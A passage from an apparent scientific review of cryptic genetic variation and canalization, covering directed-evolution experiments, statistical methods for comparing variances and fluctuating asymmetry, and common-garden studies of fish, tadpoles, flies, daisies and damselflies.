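| None | all | below 5% of the original | highest | slowest |

Two mutations produced the green colour. One of them was rarer in the strongly selected populations when selection for green began, yet both then spread fastest there. The other mutations explain why. Each protein had a 53 percent chance of acquiring at least one new mutation per generation, and mutations other than the two useful ones were 412 times as likely to occur. A protein that turned green was therefore likely to be damaged soon afterwards.

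Strong selection had favoured five mutations that help the protein fold, and a protein that folds well can tolerate more harmful mutations. One of the five, F47L, increased the share of green-glowing cells by only 7 percent when it was the sole change, but by 39 percent after random mutations had been added.

The 2019 and 2020 experiments made different comparisons, so their results do not contradict each other. The 2020 experiment had no control without accumulated mutations, so we cannot tell whether the weakly selected populations would have done better without them. Much of their variation was also not hidden, because it had dimmed the yellow fluorescence. The result fits Masel's argument that stored variation is most useful after selection has removed the worst of it.

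However, strict selection for the old task does not always make a molecule more robust. *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme* (2012) reports that selection for a new phenotype made an RNA enzyme less robust. Hayden and Wagner (2012) suggest a reason in *Environmental Change Exposes Beneficial Epistatic Interactions in a Catalytic RNA*. The mutations they studied improved the RNA's activity but reduced its stability. In the fluorescent protein, brightness and good folding went together, so selection for one improved the other.

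If stability is what matters, engineering a protein to be more stable should help it adapt. *AI-redesigned starting points and outcomes enhance protein evolution* (2026) reports a test of this with a protein-cutting enzyme from botulinum toxin. The researchers evolved the natural enzyme and a stabilized redesign in parallel on three new targets, and the redesign reportedly gave better outcomes. This supports the idea that robustness helps adaptation, but the populations had not accumulated hidden variation beforehand.

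### When accumulated variation made no difference

Smith, Hale and Neylon (2011), in *Applying neutral drift to the directed molecular evolution of a β-glucuronidase*, found no benefit from letting mutations accumulate first. Their *E. coli* enzyme normally splits one type of sugar compound (glucuronides), and they wanted it to split another (galactosides). They put the gene through four rounds of mutation, keeping only variants that still split glucuronides, and then looked for the new activity. Every improved variant had a mutation at one of four sites that earlier researchers had found by selecting for the new activity from the start. The best was about six times as efficient as the original enzyme, whereas direct selection had produced a variant with four mutations that was more than 100 times as efficient.

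One of those four mutations ruins the old activity, so it could not have accumulated during the accumulation phase. More generally, a population that must maintain an old function cannot accumulate mutations incompatible with that function, however useful they might be later. Smith and colleagues compared their results with published ones rather than with a control of their own, and they screened only a few thousand colonies, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

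Gene duplication is another way to store mutations. In 1970 the geneticist Susumu Ohno proposed that a spare copy of a gene can accumulate changes that selection would otherwise remove, and so evolve a new function. Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *A direct experimental test of Ohno’s hypothesis*, gave *E. coli* either two working copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein or one working copy and one disabled copy. The protein glows blue and green, and they selected for brighter green over five generations, with three replicates of each kind.

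The second copy did make cells more robust to mutation. After the first round of mutation, 41 percent of cells with two working copies still glowed, compared with 26 percent of cells with one. The two-copy populations also accumulated more mutations per gene in the first two generations. But relative to their starting brightness, they did not become greener any faster, and the single-copy populations were ahead in three of the five generations.

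Mihajlovic and colleagues offer two explanations for why a second gene copy did not speed adaptation. First, harmful mutations quickly disabled one of the two copies, in 38 percent of cells after one generation and 81 percent after four. Second, single mutations were enough to make the protein much greener, so populations of more than 10,000 cells found them early with or without a spare copy. The models of the yeast prion are consistent with the second explanation, since the prion gave an advantage only when adaptation required two changes. Some combinations of useful mutations did appear earlier in the two-copy populations, which suggests that a harder task might have favoured those populations. The experiment also selected for green from the first generation, though weakly at first, which left little time for variation to build up before the challenge.

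### Why readiness for one task may not carry over

Hidden mutations accumulate regardless of what the next task will be. Bloom, Romero and colleagues (2007), in *Neutral genetic drift can alter promiscuous protein functions, potentially aiding functional evolution*, measured how such mutations affect an enzyme's other abilities. They let a bacterial cytochrome P450 enzyme accumulate mutations, keeping only variants that processed at least 75 percent as much of one chosen substrate as the original. They then tested 34 of the resulting enzymes, which had an average of four amino-acid changes each, on five other substrates. Activity on a given substrate had risen nearly fourfold in some enzymes and fallen by a similar factor in others.

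Two patterns accounted for 82 percent of the differences. The larger one (62 percent) was general, with some enzymes better at nearly everything and some worse. The other (20 percent) was a shift in preference, in which enzymes that gained on molecules with fused rings tended to lose on another group, the phenolic ethers. A mutation that makes the enzyme better suited to one group can therefore make it less suited to the other.

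On three of the five substrates, the enzymes' activities were spread roughly evenly above and below the original level, as Eshel and Matessi's model predicts for variants that have rarely undergone selection. On a fourth, most enzymes had improved. The fifth closely resembles the substrate used for selection, and activity on the two changed together, so selection for activity on one had indirectly protected activity on the other.

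A large, diverse population probably contains some variants predisposed toward each task, so it can respond to either. A population recently descended from a few individuals inherits whatever predispositions they happened to have. Adaptation to the first new task can narrow a population in the same way, because the descendants of the few variants that did best replace the rest.

Hidden variation also seems to prepare populations only for tasks close to the old one. Smith and colleagues tested their stored variants on five other sugar compounds, three of which the original enzyme could not split at all. They report improved variants for only one compound, which the original enzyme already split weakly. The ribozyme and the yellow protein also started with a little of the ability that selection later improved. None of these experiments shows that hidden variation helps when a population has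 to do something entirely new.

Early performance also does not reliably show which variants are best prepared to adapt. Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, evolved four related natural enzymes towards the same new function. The enzymes' performance levelled off at different points, and one that began poor at the new function finished well above the rest.

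### From single molecules to animals

These experiments depend on mutation rates far above those of animals. The yellow protein gained nearly one amino-acid change per generation, while a human child has about one new amino-acid change across its roughly 20,000 genes. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether strong selection would have the same advantage at lower rates. At a low rate, hidden variation takes much longer to build up, but new mutations also take longer to make up for its absence, so a population that already has it may gain a larger advantage. Draghi and colleagues' model likewise predicts that robustness helps least when mutations are plentiful.

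The experimenters also made fitness depend on a single function. Zheng and colleagues moved the mutated genes into fresh bacteria every generation, so changes elsewhere in the genome could not affect the result. In an animal, a mutation hidden in one trait may be under selection through another, as *nath-10* was in nematodes. Li and colleagues warn that a variant that works in a simplified laboratory system may be inaccessible or harmful in nature. They also cite experiments in fruit-fly embryos showing that single mutations in enhancers, stretches of DNA that control where and when a gene is active, can greatly change both the level and the pattern of gene activity. If that is typical of development, fewer mutations stay hidden, though Li and colleagues say more evidence is needed.

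Sex also changes how combinations of mutations arise. The mutations in Azo* had to accumulate in the same molecule because ribozymes do not mate, whereas mating can combine alleles from different individuals and separate them again.

Waddington's inbred flies, in which he could not assimilate traits, are probably the closest animal equivalent of a control without stored variation. But inbreeding removes both visible and hidden variation, so the comparison cannot isolate the contribution of hidden variation.

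## How loss of canalization is measured

Researchers can detect canalization only from how much individuals vary, whereas they can measure a ribozyme's activity directly. To study a loss of canalization, they therefore have to estimate variances, which takes larger samples than estimating averages and is easier to get wrong. They also have to choose among several variances, and a new environment can increase one without affecting the others.

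### Three kinds of variation

Suppose a biologist raises 50 inbred lines of flies, each with its own genotype, and measures both wings of 20 flies from each line. The measurements contain three kinds of variation.

| Variation in wing length | Main source | What an increase in a new environment suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Among the averages of the lines | Genetic differences | The environment has exposed hidden genetic variation |
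| Among flies of the same line | Small differences in food, temperature and so on, and chance events in development | Development has become more sensitive to its surroundings or to chance |
| Between the two wings of one fly | Chance events that affect each side separately | Development has become less precise |

An animal's left and right wings have the same genes and almost the same surroundings. *Deviations from Symmetry* explains that the difference between them therefore measures how accurately one genetic program builds mirror-image structures. This difference does not reflect chance events that occur before the two sides begin to develop separately, because those events affect both wings alike.

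The three kinds of variation need not change together. Deleting the yeast gene HTZ1 increased variation within lines but not among them. In the made-up bristle example, flies of different genotypes began to differ in the new environment, but flies of the same genotype still had identical bristle counts, so no genotype had become less stable.

Many biologists measure only the total variance of a trait. Pertoldi and Kristensen (2015), in *A New Fluctuating Asymmetry Index, or the Solution for the Scaling Effect?*, note that some studies estimate developmental instability from a trait's variance and others from asymmetry. In a genetically mixed population, the variance also includes differences between genotypes, so an increase could come from exposed alleles, less stable development or both.

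### Estimating VA from half-siblings

Inbred lines are not available for most animals, so geneticists estimate VA from the resemblance between relatives. In the standard half-sibling design, they mate each of many males (sires) with several females, so each male's offspring by different mothers are half-siblings. They raise some of each father's offspring in the usual environment and some in the new one, then estimate how much the fathers' families differ from one another in each environment.

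An animal's breeding value is the combined average effect of its alleles on a trait, and VA is the variance of breeding values in the population. A father passes on half of his alleles, so his offspring differ from the population average by half of his breeding value. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four. The variance among fathers' families, after subtracting sampling error, is therefore a quarter of VA, and

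VA = 4 × sire variance

A sire variance of 0.05 implies a VA of 0.2, and a sire variance of 0.125 implies a VA of 0.5.

Geneticists compare fathers rather than mothers because a mother also affects her young through her eggs, her milk or where she lays. Inbred lines are easier to compare, but the differences among them include the effects of epistasis. Even when all effects are additive, the variance among fully inbred lines is twice the additive genetic variance (VA) of the population they came from. The choice between comparing fathers and comparing inbred lines changed the result in the comparisons that Riley and colleagues pooled.

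Multiplying by four also multiplies the error. Suppose a geneticist measures 1,000 offspring in each environment, from 50 fathers per environment with 20 mates each. If the true VA rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the total variance rises from 1 to 2, the two estimates of VA would have standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.18, and the geneticist would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a statistically significant increase. Failure to detect a rise in VA in a single study is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

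### Why heritability misleads

Many studies report heritability, which is VA divided by the total variance. In the same example, it hardly changes.

| | Usual environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| VA | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All other variance | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Total variance | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Heritability | 0.20 | 0.25 |

VA has risen 2.5-fold, but heritability has risen much less because the other variance has nearly doubled. If the total had risen to 3, heritability would have fallen to 0.17. New environments often increase the other variance, for example because some individuals find the unfamiliar food and others do not, so heritability tends to understate the release of hidden variation. Heritability can also rise when no hidden variation has been released. If a laboratory keeps conditions so uniform that the other variance falls from 0.8 to 0.3, heritability doubles to 0.40 while VA stays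 at 0.2.

VA alone does not predict the response to selection either. If a breeder keeps the same top fraction of animals in each generation, the response is proportional to VA divided by the square root of the total variance. In the example, the response rises by 77 percent, much more than heritability suggests and much less than VA suggests. Readers therefore need both VA and the total variance. Human studies have the same weakness when they report only heritability, or only the share of variation predicted by a polygenic score (a sum of the estimated effects of many variants).

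### Testing whether two variances differ

The oldest test divides one variance by the other and checks whether the ratio, called F, is further from 1 than chance would explain. It assumes the measurements follow a bell curve, and a few extreme individuals can produce a false result. In 1960 the statistician Howard Levene proposed a test that is less sensitive to these problems. It replaces each measurement with its distance from the average of its group, then compares the groups' average distances. For example, bristle counts of 18, 20 and 22 have distances of 2, 0 and 2, while counts of 14, 20 and 26 have distances of 6, 0 and 6. A common later version uses distances from the median.

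Detecting a loss of canalization requires large samples. A researcher needs about 190 individuals per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent increase in variance, even if the measurements follow a bell curve. About 64 per group are enough for the same chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in the average.

### Averages and scales

A variance can rise just because the average does. Suppose plants in poor soil average 10 cm tall with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and plants in rich soil average 20 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The variance is four times as large in rich soil, but the standard deviation is a tenth of the average in both soils. Researchers often correct for this by taking logarithms of the measurements or by dividing the standard deviation by the average, which gives the coefficient of variation.

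Both corrections assume that the standard deviation grows in proportion to the average, which is not true of every trait. In many counts, the variance grows in proportion to the average instead. If the average number of bristles rose from 10 to 40 and the variance also quadrupled, the coefficient of variation would fall by half, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that development had become more stable. Checking the relationship in the data before choosing a correction is safer. *Heterozygosity Maintains Developmental Stability of Sternopleural Bristles in Drosophila subobscura Interpopulation Hybrids* reports such a check in fruit flies. Flies with more bristles were also significantly more asymmetrical in 43 percent of the tests, so the researchers compared the logarithms of the variances.

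The problem is worse for traits that are either present or absent. If a fraction p of individuals have the trait, its variance is p(1 − p), which depends only on the average. Waddington's heat shock raised the share of crossveinless flies from 0 to 34 percent, which raised the variance from 0 to 0.22. But in the threshold model, the heat only moves the threshold, and the concentration of the underlying factor varies as much as before, so measuring that concentration instead of the vein would show no increase in variation.

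Most syntheses of stress experiments compare only averages. *Illustrating the importance of meta-analysing variances alongside means in ecology and evolution* reanalysed published experiments on stress during development, comparing variances as well as averages. It found effects on variance mainly in reproductive traits.

### Deaths before measurement

Severe conditions kill some individuals before anyone measures them, and those with extreme phenotypes may be the most likely to die. Suppose a new environment raises the variance of a trait from 1 to 2.25, and every individual more than 1.5 units from the average then dies. About a third of the population would die, and the variance among the survivors would be only 0.66. A researcher who measured only the survivors would wrongly conclude that the environment had made development more stable.

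Deaths can also distort estimates of VA. If a father's alleles push his offspring towards one extreme, more of them die, and the survivors from different families look more alike than the full families would. Counting the deaths in each family shows how serious the problem could be, and measuring earlier in life reduces it. A milder treatment would also reduce it, but might not expose the hidden variants.

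### How strongly a gene buffers

The experiments on HTZ1 and Hsp90 suggest a simple measure of how strongly a gene buffers mutations. Researchers can take lines carrying mutations that selection has not filtered, measure the variance among the lines with the gene working and with it impaired, and divide the second variance by the first. The ratio is above 1 if the gene buffers mutations. In the yeast experiments, it was not clearly above 1 for either HTZ1 or Hsp90.

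Geneticists also measure buffering between pairs of genes. If losing both genes impairs a cell's growth much more than the two separate losses would predict, each gene was probably compensating for the loss of the other. The result depends on how the geneticist calculates the prediction. If one mutation reduces the growth of a yeast colony to 0.7 of normal and another to 0.5, the usual "product" model multiplies the two and predicts 0.35 for the double mutant.

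Karagiannis (2025), in *A mathematical framework for the quantitative analysis of genetic buffering*, argues that this is right only when the genes act in series, so that one works on the output of the other. He treats a mutation as hiding part of the normal growth, and calculates the ratio B of hidden to visible growth. Here B is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, for the first mutation and 0.5/0.5, or 1, for the second. If the genes act in parallel, the ratios add up to 1.43, and the predicted growth is

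1/(1 + 1.43) = 0.41

A double mutant that grew at 0.38 would therefore do better than expected under the product model and worse than expected under the parallel one, so the same pair of genes would count as buffering each other in one analysis but not the other.

Using published yeast data, Karagiannis found that the product model consistently underestimated the growth of double mutants whose genes do not interact. Allowing for parallel action largely corrected this. The simple formula suits colonies, whose size does not grow exponentially. For cells that multiply exponentially, the parallel prediction changes with time, so the length of the experiment affects the result. The choice of scale matters as much here as it did for the tomato branches, where multiplying the mutations' effects explained the data better than adding them.

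### Measuring fluctuating asymmetry

Fluctuating asymmetry means small random differences between the left and right sides of a normally symmetrical body. Researchers often use it because they can measure it with a ruler or a microscope, without breeding or inbred lines. The simplest measure is the average of |R − L|, the absolute difference between the right and left sides.

This average can make development look less precise than it is, for two reasons. First, it includes any consistent difference between the sides. If every animal's right wing were 1 mm longer than its left, the average would be 1 mm even with perfectly precise development. Second, it includes measurement error. The differences between sides are often 1 percent of the trait's size or less, so a small error can account for much of the apparent asymmetry.

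Palmer and Strobeck (1992), in *Fluctuating asymmetry as a measure of developmental stability*, point out that nearly all measures of asymmetry estimate the variance of R − L. The index they recommend for separating it from measurement error requires measuring each side at least twice. An analysis of variance then divides the variation into four parts: differences in size between individuals, a consistent difference between right and left, an interaction and an error. The interaction reflects how much the difference between the sides varies from one individual to another, and the error reflects how much repeated measurements of the same side disagree. Each part has a mean square, which is its sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. The estimate is

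(interaction mean square − error mean square) / number of repeats

*Genome-wide screen for deficiencies modifying Cyclin G-induced developmental instability in Drosophila melanogaster* applies this formula to fly wings measured twice. If lengths are in millimetres, the interaction mean square is 0.050 and the error mean square is 0.010, the estimate is (0.050 − 0.010)/2, or 0.020 mm². This is half the true variance of R − L, which is 0.040 mm², so the standard deviation is 0.2 mm. If the differences follow a bell curve, the average of |R − L| is about 0.16 mm.

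Without the subtraction, the estimate would be 0.025, a quarter too high. The problem is more serious if stressed animals are harder to measure, perhaps because their wings are frayed. If the error mean square doubled to 0.020 in the stressed group, the interaction mean square would rise to 0.060 with no change in real asymmetry. The corrected estimate would still be 0.020, but the uncorrected one would rise by 20 percent.

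Asymmetry measurements vary greatly in quality. Bechshøft, Rigét and colleagues (2008), in *Fluctuating asymmetry in metric traits*, measured nine traits twice on the skulls of 691 polar bears. The average disagreement between repeated measurements ranged from 6 percent of the apparent asymmetry for skull length to 54 percent for a tooth in the lower jaw. For most traits, the average of |R − L| roughly matched the estimate based on variance, but for skull length the average was 1.0 mm and the variance-based estimate was 4.5 mm. A few very uneven skulls probably raised the variance-based estimate, because squaring the differences gives large ones extra weight.

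Palmer (1994), in *Fluctuating asymmetry analyses*, advises researchers to repeat measurements blind, use several traits that develop independently, and check whether asymmetry depends on size. He suggests that the most common oversight in the field may be failing to test whether asymmetry exceeds measurement error.

Asymmetry is better suited to comparing groups than individuals, because even perfect measurements reveal little about how stable one individual's development was. Suppose the standard deviation of R − L is twice as large under one fly's development as under another's. Each fly provides only one value of R − L per trait, so the more stable fly would be more asymmetrical about 30 percent of the time by chance.

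### Does stress increase asymmetry?

The first meta-analyses found that asymmetry was linked to both stress and fitness. *Contributions to the scientific literature on subtle asymmetries*, an annotated bibliography, quotes Leung and Forbes (1996), who described these links as "fairly weak and highly heterogeneous."

The most favourable synthesis, Beasley, Bonisoli-Alquati and Mousseau's *The use of fluctuating asymmetry* (2013), concluded that asymmetry in insects is a sensitive sign of environmental stress. The effects were larger in laboratory studies than in the field, and larger where the stress had also harmed growth, survival or other traits related to fitness. The effects of man-made and natural stresses did not differ significantly, although Beasley and colleagues had expected man-made stresses to have larger effects because insects could not have evolved buffers against them. Similarly,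 the kind of novelty made no significant difference in Riley and colleagues' comparisons of genetic variance.

In plants the evidence is mostly negative. Kozlov, Zverev and Zvereva (2022), in *Leaf size is more sensitive than leaf fluctuating asymmetry*, simulated damage by plant-eating animals and found that leaf size was a more sensitive sign of stress than leaf asymmetry. Májeková, Springer and Ferenc (2024), in *Leaf fluctuating asymmetry is not a reliable indicator of stress*, measured the leaves of 21 species blind and reviewed 51 earlier studies. According to Kozlov (2025), in *Fluctuating asymmetry in ecological and environmental research*, asymmetry rose significantly with stress in 39 percent of the review's 131 combinations of species and stress. Chance alone would produce about three such results, so either the effect is sometimes real or something biased the measurements.

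Kozlov and Zvereva (2015), in *Confirmation bias in studies of fluctuating asymmetry*, asked 31 scientists with experience of the method to measure scanned images of the same 100 leaves from a single birch tree. Those who believed the leaves came from a heavily polluted site reported significantly more asymmetry than those who believed the site was clean.

When researchers measure blind, the effect of stress often disappears:

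- Copper and nickel stunted cucumbers, sweet peppers and beans but did not make their leaves more asymmetrical, as *Experimental Evidence Questions the Relationship between Stress and Fluctuating Asymmetry in Plants* reports.
- Pollution had no overall effect on asymmetry in 18 species of woody plants growing near 18 industrial sites, according to *How reproducible are the measurements of leaf fluctuating asymmetry?*
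- A reported increase in the wing asymmetry of butterflies at forest edges did not reappear in Kozlov (2024), in *Blind measurements did not confirm effects of forest fragmentation on fluctuating asymmetry*.

Selective publication adds to the problem. If researchers publish every result, small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If they leave weak results unpublished, the published small studies will show mostly strong effects. Palmer (1999), in *Detecting Publication Bias in Meta-analyses*, found the second pattern in a meta-analysis of asymmetry and success in attracting mates. The meta-analysis had also excluded the six results that most strongly contradicted its hypothesis. It reported an average correlation of −0.42, but Palmer's recalculation from the same 140 results gave −0.23. Asymmetry would then explain less than 6 percent of the variation in attractiveness,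 and Palmer considered even this an overestimate.

*Direct and indirect tests for publication bias* describes a later search for unpublished studies of the same question. It found no significant difference in effect between published and unpublished work. But the search found only a moderate number of unpublished studies, and scientists may prefer to share results that fit the hypothesis. Palmer had also found a strong link between small samples and large effects among unpublished results. Registering the analysis in advance is a better safeguard. Bushell, Heil and colleagues (2021) registered theirs for *A Pre-registered Meta-analysis Based on Three Empirical Studies* and found no association between a stress hormone in the womb and asymmetry in human infants.

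### Asymmetry and other measures of stability

Even a real change in asymmetry may reveal little about canalization. Hoffmann and Woods (2001), quoted in the bibliography *Contributions to the scientific literature on subtle asymmetries*, reviewed studies that had measured both canalization and asymmetry in several environments, and found little association between an environment's effects on one and its effects on the other. The same bibliography cites a meta-analysis in which genetic diversity within individuals, long thought to stabilize development, explained only about 1 percent of the variation in asymmetry.

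Stress can also affect asymmetry differently across traits of the same animal or across species. In bumblebees, a plant toxin, parasites and heat each made the wings more unequal in size but not in shape, according to *Stressful conditions reveal decrease in size, modification of shape*. *Associations Between Developmental Stability, Canalization, and Phenotypic Plasticity* reports that alternating flood and drought made leaves smaller in three of four plant species. Asymmetry fell in two of the four, rose in one and did not change in the other.

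One possible reason is that asymmetry also depends on how fast a plant grows. Crowding made the leaves of velvetleaf, a common weed, more symmetrical. *Associations between leaf developmental stability, variability, canalization, and phenotypic plasticity* suggests that leaves may grow fastest and least evenly in good conditions. A stress that slows growth could then make a plant more symmetrical while making its development less stable in other ways.

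## Field and common-garden studies of populations in new environments

Biologists usually look for hidden variation in natural populations by comparing families in a common garden, where all the animals or plants grow up in the same surroundings and differences between families mostly reflect their genes. They raise some members of each family in conditions like those in which the population evolved, and others in conditions it might meet after colonizing a new place.

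### Fresh water and a diet of shrimp

The threespine stickleback is a small fish that has repeatedly colonized fresh water from the sea. Its freshwater populations have often quickly evolved smaller bodies, which is puzzling because oceanic sticklebacks vary little in size. McGuigan and colleagues (2011), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation and Body Size Evolution in Threespine Stickleback*, reared fish from an oceanic population at high and low salinity. Genetic variance in body size was low at high salinity and significantly greater at low salinity. *Feed competition reduces heritable variation for body weight in Litopenaeus vannamei*, a study of farmed shrimp, gives the stickleback estimates of additive genetic variance as 0.085 at high salinity and 3.289 at low salinity. This is a 39-fold increase, but the ratio is imprecise because the first estimate is so close to zero. If the true value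 at high salinity were 0.5, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

Low salinity does not have this effect in every species. *Transgenerational plasticity and the capacity to adapt to low salinity* found that eastern oyster larvae showed similar genetic variation in size at normal and low salinity, and families that grew fast in one also grew fast in the other. The researchers suggest that the low-salinity water may not have been stressful enough.

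A new diet can also expose variation. Most tadpoles eat tiny particles of plant matter and detritus, but spadefoot toads of the genus *Spea* have evolved a second kind of tadpole, with a shorter gut and larger jaw muscles, that eats fairy shrimp and other tadpoles. Ledón-Rettig, Pfennig and Crespi (2010), in *Diet and hormonal manipulation reveal cryptic genetic variation*, asked whether the ancestors of *Spea* could have carried hidden variation in such traits. They used Couch's spadefoot (*Scaphiopus couchii*), which has kept the old diet, as a stand-in for those ancestors. They raised nine families on ground fish food, which resembles detritus, or on brine shrimp.

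| Trait | Heritability on detritus (95% interval) | Heritability on shrimp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Body length | 0.05 (−0.12 to 0.09) | 0.50 (0.34 to 0.65) |
| Developmental stage | 0 (−0.13 to 0) | 0.33 (0.20 to 0.49) |
| Gut length | 0.12 (−0.04 to 0.25) | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.40) |
| Jaw-muscle width | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.33) | 0.19 (0.03 to 0.33) |

The tadpoles in each family were full siblings, so besides VA, these figures include interactions between alleles and any influence of the mother. For body length, the rise in heritability does reflect larger differences between families, since the variance among families rose nearly elevenfold while the total variance fell slightly.

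Nine families is a small sample, however. As a rough guide, if the true variance among families were the same on both diets, one estimate would be more than 4.4 times the other by chance in about one comparison in 20. The variance in body length differed by more than that between diets. The variance in gut length differed only about twofold, and its two intervals overlap, although the paper counts the difference as significant.

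The shrimp diet slowed the tadpoles' growth and raised their level of the stress hormone corticosterone, so it was stressful as well as unusual. Adding the hormone to the water of tadpoles on the usual diet also increased the heritability of gut length and developmental stage. It did not increase the heritability of body length, and it lowered that of jaw-muscle width. The hormone may therefore be part of the mechanism, but it cannot be all of it, because it made guts longer relative to body size, while shrimp made them shorter.

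### Crowding as a second condition

A population that enters a new environment usually meets several new conditions at once. In *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation*, Terry, Nesta and colleagues (2026) combined the shrimp diet with crowding in another species, the eastern spadefoot (*Scaphiopus holbrookii*). They collected eight clutches of eggs in Indiana and kept either three or eight siblings in each container. All the tadpoles had as much food as they could eat, so the crowded ones sensed more competitors but did not go hungry.

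| Trait | Heritability when uncrowded (detritus → shrimp) | Heritability when crowded (detritus → shrimp) |
|---|---|---|
| Body length | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.25 |
| Gut length | 0.49 → 0.24 | 0.27 → 0.66 |
| Jaw-muscle area | 0.21 → 0.05 | 0.03 → 0.12 |
| Tail depth | 0.04 → 0.26 | 0.06 → 0.05 |

Terry and colleagues conclude that shrimp exposed hidden variation in the first three traits only when tadpoles were crowded, perhaps because the two stresses together disturb development more than either alone. Carnivorous *Spea* tadpoles are also most common in ponds that are both crowded and rich in shrimp.

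The statistical evidence is much weaker than it looks. The paper reports P < 10⁻¹⁵ for all eight comparisons of heritability, including one between 0.06 and 0.05. The team simulated 10,000 heritabilities for each treatment and tested whether the sets differed, and with that many simulated values even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The real uncertainty comes from having only eight families, with about eight tadpoles measured per family in each treatment. By the standard formula, the rise in the heritability of gut length from 0.27 to 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.4, as large as the rise itself.

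Terry and colleagues are also inconsistent about tail depth. They describe it as largely unaffected, yet its heritability increased more in uncrowded tadpoles than the heritability of body length or jaw-muscle area did in crowded ones.

The idea is worth a larger test, because crowding could explain why similar experiments have had different results. The 2010 experiment kept five tadpoles in 800 millilitres of water, a density between the two that Terry's team compared.

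### Traits that are all or nothing

Female yellow dung flies usually have three compartments for storing sperm, but a few have four. For *High temperatures reveal cryptic genetic variation in a polymorphic female sperm storage organ* (2011), Berger, Bauerfeind and colleagues reared flies from 12 populations at three temperatures and collected extensive field data. Higher temperatures made females with four compartments more common and revealed what the team calls "striking hidden genetic variation" in the trait.

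In the threshold model, this could happen without any loss of canalization. Suppose two families differ by half a standard deviation in the underlying quantity, and the threshold for a fourth compartment lies three standard deviations above the lower family's average. Then 0.1 percent of that family and 0.6 percent of the other have four compartments. If warmth raises both averages by two standard deviations, the figures become 16 and 31 percent. The underlying difference between the families is unchanged, but selection can now act on it easily.

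The variation may have been partly exposed to selection. Growth rate and the number of compartments both differed genetically with latitude, and Berger and colleagues suspect that selection on metabolic rate shaped the genetics of the organ. That would resemble *nath-10* in nematodes, whose hidden effect accompanied a visible effect on reproduction. *Growth rate mediates hidden developmental plasticity* (Walters, Berger and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that also used pesticides and food restriction, argues that genetic assimilation could act on the trait even if random developmental errors first produced it.

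*Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance* measured survival, another all-or-nothing trait, outdoors in two species of *Senecio* daisy. One grows low on Mount Etna in Sicily, and the other on lava above 2,000 metres. The team crossed 36 to 38 fathers of each species with a similar number of mothers and planted 19,232 seeds at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 metres. They followed the seedlings through the summer and estimated VA from the differences between fathers.

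For both species, genetic variance in survival was close to zero at the native elevation and greater at the other species' elevation. Shuffling the survival records among families 200 times produced smaller variances than those observed in the novel environments, so the variance there was probably real. The comparison between elevations is less certain, because the team considered the evidence for a difference strong if the probability that one variance exceeded the other was above 90 percent, a fairly lenient standard.

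The way the team measured variance also makes an increase likely. They divided the genetic variance in survival by the square of average survival, because this ratio determines how fast fitness can evolve. Suppose a seedling survives if its hardiness exceeds a threshold, and a new site lowers survival from 90 to 30 percent. The ratio would rise about 35-fold even if the genetic variance in hardiness stayed the same. Selection would have more variation to act on without any change in how alleles affect hardiness.

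Genetic variance in development time, measured as the days a seedling took to produce ten leaves, changed in the opposite direction. It was more than twice as large within the native range as at the novel elevation, where it was close to zero. Early deaths may have contributed to this result for the lowland species, because only about a quarter of its seedlings reached ten leaves at 2,000 metres. Early deaths cannot easily explain the result for the highland species, whose seedlings mostly died later. Families that developed faster in the native range tended to survive better at the novel elevation, although this correlation was significant only when the team compared whole families instead of fathers.

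### Unfamiliar day lengths

None of these experiments separates the effect of the new environment's novelty from the effect of its particular conditions. Low salinity, for example, might increase genetic variance in body size even in sticklebacks that have lived in fresh water for thousands of years. To separate the two effects, researchers need to rear populations from each environment in both environments.

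In *Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints*, Johansson, Watts and colleagues (2021) studied the damselfly *Lestes sponsa*. In the north it has a short summer to grow, and it uses day length to judge how much time is left. They collected mated females in northern Sweden and in Poland, then reared their offspring under the day lengths and temperatures of either place, with 33 to 43 families in each combination of origin and conditions. They measured development time, body mass, wing length and a combined index of body size.

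Unfamiliar day lengths did not generally increase genetic variance, either in single traits or in all four together. Development time tended to vary more among Polish damselfly families under northern conditions, but Swedish damselflies showed no matching increase under southern conditions. Researchers testing only the Polish damselflies might have interpreted the increase as a release of hidden variation.

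In damselflies from both regions, families that took longer to develop also grew larger under northern day lengths, but development time and size were unrelated under southern day lengths. The relationship therefore depended on the day length itself, not on whether that day length was new to the damselflies.

Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had limited power for subtle comparisons, but it included about four times as many families as either tadpole experiment. With about 40 families, chance alone would rarely make one variance more than twice another if the researchers knew each family's average exactly. They measured at most six larvae per family in each treatment, so chance could produce a larger difference than that, but they would have been unlikely to miss an elevenfold increase like the one in tadpole body length.

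### The pooled evidence

In *Environmental effects on the structure of the G-matrix* (2015), Wood and Brodie used published estimates of the G-matrix, which lists the VA of each trait and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits. They compared how much the matrix differed between environments with how much it differed between populations of one species raised in a common garden. Johansson and colleagues report that, in this study, the novelty of an environment had no significant effect on how much the matrix changed. Wood and Brodie thought this might be because there was no objective measure of novelty. In another meta-analysis (2016), they did find an association between novelty and increased genetic variation, but Noble, Radersma and Uller (2019) found no overall effect on the total amount in theirs.

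Riley and colleagues had enough statistical power to detect a general increase in variance with either kind of novelty, but they found none. However, they measured the total variance of several traits together, which can conceal opposite changes. In the Etna study, for example, variance rose in survival and fell in development time, so the total for a study like it might show little change.

The individual cases also do not closely follow the pattern in the pooled studies, where genetic variance rose only if researchers counted every kind. The sticklebacks and daisies showed increases in additive genetic variance (VA) alone, while the damselflies showed no general increase even though the full-sibling design included every kind. The pattern may hold on average, but it does not explain why these studies disagree.

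### Why the findings differ

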